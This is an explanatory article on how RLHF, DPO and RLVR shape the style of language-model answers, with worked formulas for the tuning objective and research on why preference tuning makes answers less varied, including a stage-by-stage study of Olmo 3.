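# How RLHF shapes the style of language-model answers, and whether models can report it

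## What does preference tuning do to a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is one form of preference tuning, which means any training on judgements of which of two answers is better. Researchers developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries. OpenAI made it famous at the end of 2022 by naming it as the method behind ChatGPT.

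Preference tuning aims to make answers more useful, and raters judge that it does. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way and named the result InstructGPT. Their raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights) to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training also changes how answers sound, and this effect is hard to separate from the gain in usefulness. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style.

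### From predicting text to answering questions

Every chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that developers train on a very large text collection to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Given some text, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Generation works this way both before and after preference tuning.

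Nothing in pretraining marks a question as something to answer. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to produce text about executive orders, online gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The prompt "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What should I do?" can illustrate how a model's answers change at each stage of training. (All the answers below, and the numbers attached to them, are invented.) A base model might continue the prompt with "Posted Tuesday, 14 replies. Same here, ours is a beagle. Has anyone tried a white noise machine?" This is a good prediction of what would follow the question on a web page.

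Post-training is everything that developers do after the base model is finished, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example dialogues and continue the same next-token training on them, normally scoring only the model's predictions of the assistant's words, not the user's. They wrap each dialogue in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that shows whose turn it is. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives about 0.6 billion tokens of dialogue against 4 trillion of pretraining text, or one part in more than six thousand. After SFT, the model might answer the dog question with "Talk to your neighbour first. If the barking goes on, keep a log and call the council."

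SFT trains the model to imitate one given answer, token by token, but the examples don't show which other answers would have been worse. Preference tuning supplies that information through judgments of whole answers.

### Judgements, scores and the objective

Preference tuning starts with a set of comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so two people with the same instructions preferred different answers on roughly one pair in four.

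Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their particular raters and researchers, not to "human values" in general. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements, and that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi. They also say that paying raters per example gives them a reason to hurry, and that requiring text to meet certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers.

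For the dog question, a rater might see the SFT answer beside this one: "That sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry you're losing sleep. Some things to try: 1. Talk to your neighbour. 2. Keep a log of the barking. 3. Contact the council." The advice is identical, so if the rater picks the sympathetic list, only its manner can explain the choice. The record of the comparison includes the two texts and which one won, but not the reason.

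Raters can't score every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model on their choices: a second network, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, that gives any answer a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in 1952:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

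Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive. The logistic function, σ, turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters made as probable as possible.

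That formula assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. If half the raters like sympathy and half find it cloying, a sympathetic answer gets a single middling score that hides the split. The reward model's predictions are also imprecise. In a test that split the InstructGPT raters into groups, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of left-out raters about 70% of the time.

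Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model returns one number for the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts, with no human labels on any of them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which in compact notation is:

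maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt from the training collection, and y is an answer that the model itself writes to it.
- E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, meaning the average score over many such prompts and answers.
- π is the model in training, regarded as a list of probabilities for every possible answer. π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.
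- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. For each answer that π writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under π than under π_ref, then average. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly.
- β (beta) is the price of moving. A high β keeps the model near its starting point, and a low one lets it chase the score.

The second term, β times the divergence, is the KL penalty. Suppose only two answers to the dog question exist. The SFT model writes the plain one 80% of the time and the sympathetic list 20% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.2, for an average of 0.40. If training moves the split to 30% and 70%, the average rises by 0.50 to 0.90, and the KL divergence from the SFT model is about 0.58. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.06, much smaller than the gain. With β at 1, the penalty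 is about 0.58, which exceeds the gain, so training produces a smaller shift.

Nobody wrote a rule in favour of numbered lists at any point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the model doesn't collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. (How much variety it can preserve depends on the exact solution of the objective.)

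### Later variants, and who does the judging now

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the objective so that an answer's reward becomes β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), its probability under the tuned model over its probability under the reference model. A leftover term depends only on the prompt and cancels whenever one compares two answers. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and the result is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that needs only pairs of answers:

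loss = −log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] )

A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. Each training step makes A more probable and B less so, and pushes hardest on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The dog pair would go into this loss without being scored first. The method still assumes that each answer has a single strength, and it still uses β.

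Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the number is right or the code passes its tests. No program can check advice about a barking dog, so RLVR never scores that prompt. RLVR can still affect the answer, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. RLVR does not always include a KL penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report that the RLVR stage of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ran without one.

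Developers also choose the order of the stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, both for a version that reasons in writing before it answers and for one that answers directly. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then RLVR for the older OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5, another open model.

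Only some of the feedback in RLHF now comes from humans. Some laboratories have a model produce the comparisons from a written set of principles, as Šekrst explains; Anthropic's version, used for its Claude models, is called Constitutional AI. A newer method uses rubrics. Lambert reproduces instructions for a model to write a rubric for a single prompt, with an importance weight from 1 to 10 for each criterion, so that a grader can apply it consistently. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, according to Karouzos and colleagues, the developers used about 260,000 preference pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model, and SFT examples that drew on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model trained this way partly imitates the style of older tuned models.

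In several 2026 recipes, developers also train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their full recipes, so outsiders can't tell what share of the judgements behind those models came from people.

### Style as something to measure

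Most of a language model's style can be counted. Length is the number of words or tokens, and formatting is the number of headings, lists, bold phrases and emojis. Vocabulary is measured by how often particular words and set phrases occur, compared with human writing or with the base model. Measuring emotional tone requires a rater or a classifier to score warmth, anger or sadness. Hedging is measured by the density of qualifiers such as "may" and "it depends", and by whether the answer commits to anything. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, which is a crude measure of commitment.

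Lambert prints a pair of answers that shows the first two features. Both come from the same base model and respond to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version further trained with DPO wrote about twice as much, even though its developers used a form of DPO that controls for length: two paragraphs, five numbered points with bold labels, four applications, four numbered challenges and a closing paragraph. The two answers contain similar information, though one pair doesn't show how the versions differ on average.

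The remaining feature, variety across samples, can't be seen in a single answer. A user who asks about the dog once sees a sensible list, and would have to ask many times to find out that it's nearly always the same list. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt and compared them in several ways, including by the range of word sequences and by the average distance in meaning between pairs. These two measures can give different results, since 16 answers may have almost no phrases in common and still give the same advice.

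Style and content also overlap. "A white noise machine helps" and "a white noise machine may help some people" differ in hedging, but they also make different claims.

### Four things that people call a "filter"

Users who find a chatbot bland often say that it has a filter. "Filter" can refer to at least four mechanisms, and an unfiltered text exists in only some of them.

SFT, preference tuning and RLVR change a model's weights. If the tuned model rarely says "your neighbour is being a selfish idiot", that is because training has made the sentence improbable, not because something has removed it from the model's output.

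A **system prompt** is text that a developer or provider places before the conversation, often where the user can't see it. Lambert notes that developers use it to supply the date or to patch behaviour. If a company wrote "Do not recommend contacting the authorities", the answer about the dog would no longer mention the council. If the company then deleted that line, the same weights might produce the recommendation again.

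**An external classifier** is a separate program that reads the prompt or the answer and blocks or replaces text. With a classifier, there can be a draft that the user never sees. For example, the model writes something about sedating the dog, but the user gets a stock refusal. An older, cruder method, which Ouyang and colleagues mention briefly, blocks certain words while the model is generating.

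Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final answer can differ from that reasoning. For example, the reasoning might consider moving house while the answer leaves that option out. The same weights produce both texts, and the reasoning isn't necessarily the more candid one. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that such reasoning can be a justification after the fact.

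A preference-tuned model has one set of weights, which produces one set of probabilities for the next token. It doesn't first compose what the base model would have written and then clean it up, so the idea of a hidden, honest answer doesn't fit preference tuning, though it fits an external classifier fairly well. Developers may keep the base model as a separate file, and they often run a frozen reference model alongside during training, but neither is a layer inside the finished chatbot.

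A tuned model can still return to its old behaviour, though. Šekrst ran small tuned models without their chat templates and found that they largely stopped describing themselves as they had been trained to, and produced text closer to a base model's. Leaving out the template had a stronger effect than any rewording of the question. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems. It is consistent with training having made certain answers likely in a certain setting, so that changing the setting made others likely again. How much information a model could have about each of these "filters" varies, because a system prompt is part of its input and a change to its weights is not.

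## Why does training against a reward make answers more alike?

The objective in the previous section has an exact solution, so we can calculate what a model would write if preference tuning succeeded completely. Often it would write nearly the same thing every time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a coffee joke five times and each time gave the one about the coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse" (a mode is a peak in a statistical distribution). They disagree about how much of it comes from the objective, the raters, or the way training proceeds.

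### What the objective asks for

For a single prompt x, the solution is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward / β), then dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, gives probabilities that add up to one.

To see why no other distribution does better, rearrange the formula to give the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Put that into the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel:

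E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z(x), so it can only improve the objective by shrinking the KL divergence in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. This is a theorem, and it assumes nothing about the raters or the quality of the reward. DPO has the same optimum, though real training runs stop short of it.

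Z(x) drops out when one compares two answers:

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β)

With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.2 for answer A over answer B multiplies the odds that the model writes A rather than B by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the two answers started out equally likely, they end up at 88% and 12%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same lead means that raters would pick A about 55% of the time, so a 55–45 split among raters becomes an 88–12 split in what the model writes. For answers that start out equally likely, the optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, which here is the tenth power. Only a β of 1 would reproduce the raters' split, and matching that split is not part of the objective. The model would get the highest average reward by writing the favourite every time, and only the penalty keeps it from doing so.

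The same arithmetic applies to kinds of answer. If every sympathetic list scores 0.2 more than every plain paragraph, the odds of getting a list rise 7.4-fold, however many wordings of each exist. So a model can vary its wording and still give almost everyone the same kind of answer.

In the dog example, the lead was one point, and the SFT model wrote the sympathetic list 20% of the time. At the optimum, that share rises to about 40% with β at 1 and to 99.98% with β at 0.1.

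The values of β that developers use vary widely. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, used 0.1 for a variant of DPO. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as common in reinforcement learning. They calculate that, at this value, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's becomes more than 10^43 times as likely, even if the two were equally likely before training. Values from different projects aren't strictly comparable, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that developers can't simply raise β until the variety returns, because a high β also keeps the model close to its starting point, which people like less.

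A reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, and some of the difference is error. With β at 0.001, a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000, whether the gap reflects a real preference or a quirk of the reward model.

### Possible answers that never appear

An obvious objection is that every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability, because the formula multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a corollary and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse.

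The corollary is correct, but the conclusion follows only if "collapse" means a probability of exactly zero. In the dog example with β at 0.1, the plain answer keeps a probability of about 1 in 5,500, so someone who asked 16 times would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing it. At odds of 10^43 to one, nobody would ever see it. Language models also compute next-token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, before or after tuning, so a model that gave everyone the same coffee joke would still count as uncollapsed by this standard.

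### Raters who like the familiar

So far the reward has been a given. Zhang and colleagues argue that the judgements behind it already favour sameness. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have met before, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do this too, then among answers of equal quality they will lean towards the more familiar-sounding one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and they use a base model's probability for a text as the measure of how familiar it sounds. In their model of the raters, the reward is:

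r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. (A further noise term depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Substituting this into the optimum gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The second factor is the same for all equally good answers, so among them the optimum is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled.

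Suppose three coffee jokes are equally funny, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is zero, the power is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common joke then makes up more than three-quarters of the answers, although no rater thought it was funnier. A lower β also increases the power, which makes this worse.

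The derivation is sound, but its conclusion depends on α being above zero. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's per-token probability under two base models. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to predict which answer in each pair was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

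They also used five smaller base models to test 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This check is weaker because it doesn't hold correctness constant. GPT-4 also made the judgements in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so at least part of the evidence reflects a model's preferences rather than people's.

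Raters probably lean towards typical text, but the reason is less clear. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. In that case, some of the preference attributed to bias in the regression would be sound judgement.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so combining 0.57 with a β of 0.1 to get a power of 6.7 would be wrong. If all answers were 200 tokens long, the whole-answer α would be 200 times smaller and the power only about 1.03, or about 3.9 with a β of 0.001. The bias also concerns a base model's probabilities, while the penalty normally refers to the SFT model, and the two powers combine into one only if these models are the same.

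*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that if raters do prefer conventional answers, more preference data won't remove that bias, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain it.

### Answers with equal scores

RLVR typically gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong one a score of 0. The exponential factor in the optimum is therefore the same for all correct answers, so their probabilities keep the ratios they had under the reference model. If the reference model uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that changing β doesn't affect these ratios. A lower β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't increase the rarer method's share of the correct answers.

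β does matter when both the scores and the starting probabilities differ. In one of their examples, a common answer scores 0.75 and a rarer one scores 1. The common answer starts out nearly seven times as likely. With β above about 0.13 the common answer stays ahead, and below that value the rare one overtakes it. The two are equally likely only at the crossing point. From results like these, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings ask for a distribution with one dominant peak, and that diversity collapse is what correct optimisation produces.

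That conclusion fits RLHF better than RLVR. In RLVR, correct answers get equal scores, so training should remove only the wrong answers, and the target is otherwise no narrower than the reference model already was. In RLHF, a reward model gives answers different scores, and when β is low, those differences make the target narrow.

Their one chat experiment had mixed results. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on real user prompts against a reward model, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Training made the answers more varied in wording, with variety of word sequences rising from 0.41 to about 0.50, but a little more alike in meaning, with variety of meaning falling from 0.220 to about 0.193. The number of clearly different answers per prompt was 4.0 before training and 3.9 or 4.0 after, a difference within the margin of error. These effects are much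 smaller than the extreme ratios in the theory, which describe a fully reached optimum.

### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

Another explanation is that the penalty itself makes answers more alike. KL divergence isn't symmetric. The standard penalty, reverse KL or KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over answers from the model in training. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over answers from the reference model, so it heavily penalizes making any of those answers very unlikely. Textbooks describe reverse KL as seeking a single peak of the reference distribution and forward KL as covering all of them.

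In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify reverse KL as a primary cause of diversity collapse in RLVR. They report that a model trained with reverse KL settled on a single style of solution, while one trained with forward KL produced several. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and measured how many problems it solved at least once in several attempts. A model with varied approaches should gain more from extra attempts.

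| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved. The model trained on database questions from Bird and was tested on separate questions from the same set. Spider is another set of database questions, and the last column is the average across several mathematics tests.

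All three kinds of training raised the score for a single attempt on Bird and lowered the score for 16 attempts. Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on Bird, and reverse KL did better than no penalty. Forward KL did better than reverse KL only on Spider and mathematics, which the model didn't train on. This is good evidence that forward KL protects old skills, but weaker evidence about its effect on variety.

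The forward version also changed more than the direction of the divergence. Li and colleagues applied their penalty only to problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts, using saved correct answers. They describe this as rehearsal of what the model already knows. The gain could come from the rehearsal rather than the choice of divergence.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the textbook intuition itself. It comes from cases where the model is too simple for its target, as when someone fits one bell curve to data with two peaks. Reverse KL then picks a peak and forward KL spreads the curve over both. A distribution flexible enough to take any shape will match the target under either measure. Swapping the penalty in the objective does something else: it changes the target. With forward KL, the optimum becomes:

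π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

Λ (lambda) is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Forward KL also leaves the ratios between equally scored answers unchanged, so a correct but rare answer stays rare relative to a common one with the same score.

The direction of the KL penalty still matters, however. In the dog example with β at 0.1, the forward formula gives the sympathetic list about 92%, against 99.98% for the reverse one, so the plain answer would appear about once in 13 tries instead of once in 5,500. With β at 0.001, the forward formula gives the list 99.9%, and its advantage mostly disappears in practice. The mathematics therefore supports GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that the strength of the penalty and the gaps between rewards usually matter more than direction, but forward KL keeps an advantage at moderate values of β. The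 question of direction doesn't apply to training with no KL penalty, such as the RLVR stage of Olmo 3.

### When common answers get more practice

The optimum keeps equally scored answers in their original ratio, but training doesn't always do so. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. They tried a range of values for β, and all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single digit. In most of them it was 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum can't turn a modest preference into a near-certainty or make the less likely digit win, so something in the training process must have contributed.

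Without a penalty, the objective doesn't fix the ratio. Lanchantin and colleagues note that if several answers share the highest reward, putting all the probability on one of them is an optimal solution. Any other split among them is equally optimal, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this path favours whatever is already common. Expected return is the average reward, in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability. An answer that the model writes often therefore gets more reinforcement than an equally good one that it writes rarely. They prove this for a very simple learner that picks from a fixed list of answers and improves in infinitely small steps:

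d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The left side is the rate at which answer i gains on answer j. Each p is an answer's current probability, and each a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a model can give two good answers, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a reward of 1 each, or a bad answer, with a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The first answer therefore becomes more likely relative to the second, which makes its next push larger relative to the second's.

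Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, which is too strong. As the bad answer disappears, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages approach zero and the drift almost stops. If every answer earned the same reward from the start, the probabilities wouldn't change. In their abstract, they describe the log of the ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, but the equation they prove also includes the current probabilities, so the rate keeps changing. They also say that KL regularisation doesn't affect the result as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and the penalised objective has the optimum given above, where equally good answers keep their ratio. Their more modest claim, that the penalty opposes the drift and needs careful tuning, is consistent with the runs that ended on a single digit.

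Their clearest demonstration uses a small system, not a language model, trained to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. With standard training, the system ended up almost entirely in one of them, even with a bonus for randomness. When they divided each reward by how often the system reached that outcome, it visited all four. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a related argument for changing the update so that each action can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement.

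A model's limited flexibility may also make its answers more alike. With right-or-wrong rewards and a very small β, the ideal target is the reference distribution with the wrong answers removed, which a network may be unable to represent exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small β then favours whichever achievable distribution makes fewer errors, however far it lies from the reference model. A narrow set of safe answers makes few errors, so training moves towards one. The paper presents this step as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about any particular network.

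None of these mechanisms guarantees that a finished model will lack variety. Its variety also depends on how varied the reference model's answers were, which depends on the earlier training stages. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give answers more varied than the texts they are meant to match, and that SFT can raise or lower variety to correct a mismatch, depending on the model and the dataset.

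## Which stage of training narrows the answers?

People often blame RLHF for the loss of variety, partly because of a mistake about one model. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus described text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. When asked "Are bugs real?", it repeatedly replied that the question has no single answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. It often gave its next token a probability above 99%. Davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, gave far more varied replies.

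The same contrast appeared with random numbers. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When Janus edited answers to the bug question partway through, the model usually returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities used to pick each token, didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

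The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Janus then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002, corrected the post, and announced the correction in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data with a different method. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply that also came out of work at Conjecture, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly, which is a form of SFT.

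The reply also includes tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF and which didn't settle on 97. Over four prompts for random numbers, the base model, davinci, wasn't consistently more varied than the two tuned ones. Janus also gave the example of a story about a lawyer working for a chatbot, which text-davinci-002 kept cutting short by having a character walk out. Davinci did much the same in six of ten attempts, although the test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

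The number tests measured how widely a model spread its probabilities over a single next token. A commenter objected that a model can have many options at each word and still reach the same outcome every time, citing an RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The commenter also found the poems of text-davinci-003 much more alike than those of text-davinci-002. Answering this objection requires a measure that compares the meaning of whole answers. Finding the responsible stage also requires copies of one model saved before and after each stage.

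### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues had both in April 2026. The developers of Olmo 3 publish its weights after every stage of training, along with the data, and the study compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each:

- the base model
- three versions from the "Think" lineage, which reasons in writing before it answers, saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning
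- three versions from the "Instruct" lineage, which answers directly, saved at the same points
- six "RL-Zero" models, for which the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and most had 500 prompts. Every model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the Think models' written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

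Their main measure uses a small network that turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The semantic diversity of K answers is then:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ cos(e_i, e_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of answer i, and the sum covers every pair of answers. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The formula subtracts the average similarity from 1, so 16 identical answers score 0. Suppose a model answers the barking-dog question with the same list 15 times and with a different kind of answer once, and the cosine between the two is 0.6. Of the 120 pairs, 105 have a cosine of 1 and 15 have a cosine of 0.6, so the average is 0.95 and D is 0.05.

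Averaged over all the tasks, the base model scored 0.32 for diversity, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The next table shows how much each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
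| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened at SFT. Its 2.3 million SFT examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this explains the drop. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, and its loss of diversity was spread over SFT and DPO.

The Instruct row is easy to misread because the developers started Instruct from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base model, and gave it a second round of SFT on the broader data. Diversity fell from 100 to 38 after the first round of SFT, rose to 62 after the second, then fell to 39 after DPO and 34 after reinforcement learning. The second round raised variety on 13 of the 15 tasks, so SFT can evidently narrow or widen a model's answers, depending on the examples and the model it starts from.

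The same goes for DPO. It lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by 4, but Think had only 38 points left. DPO therefore removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity and 11% of Think's, a smaller but still large contrast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because in most respects these models had barely changed. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. When a GPT model compared their stories with the base model's, it chose theirs about half the time.

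One RL-Zero model did improve a great deal after longer training on code. It solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test on which the base model solved at most 18%. Its answers as a whole stayed as varied as before, but its correct programs became less varied. They scored 0.124 on a diversity measure designed for code, close to Think's 0.126 and below the base model's 0.168, so most of the variety the model kept was in programs that didn't work.

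Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering is what makes the answers so similar. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, and report that diversity didn't recover on any task. Their own figures contradict this for summaries of Reddit posts, where the finished Think model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. On most other tasks, skipping the reasoning made little difference to diversity.

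### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this desirable loss of variety from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues calculated diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, Instruct's diversity was 0.094 lower than the base model's across all answers and 0.061 lower across correct answers, so about 65% of the loss came from narrowing among correct answers and the rest from removing wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 57% to 64% of the loss to this narrowing for mathematics, 83% for IFEval (which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions), 38% for MBPP (short programming exercises) and under 10% for HumanEval.

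These shares are rough. The published averages for Instruct imply about 62% for MBPP, so the two shares may have been swapped. The correct-only measure also needs at least two right answers to the same prompt, so it leaves out most of the hard problems for a weak model and compares the base and tuned models on different sets of problems. Despite both problems, the general conclusion still holds that removing errors explains most of the loss on HumanEval and very little on IFEval.

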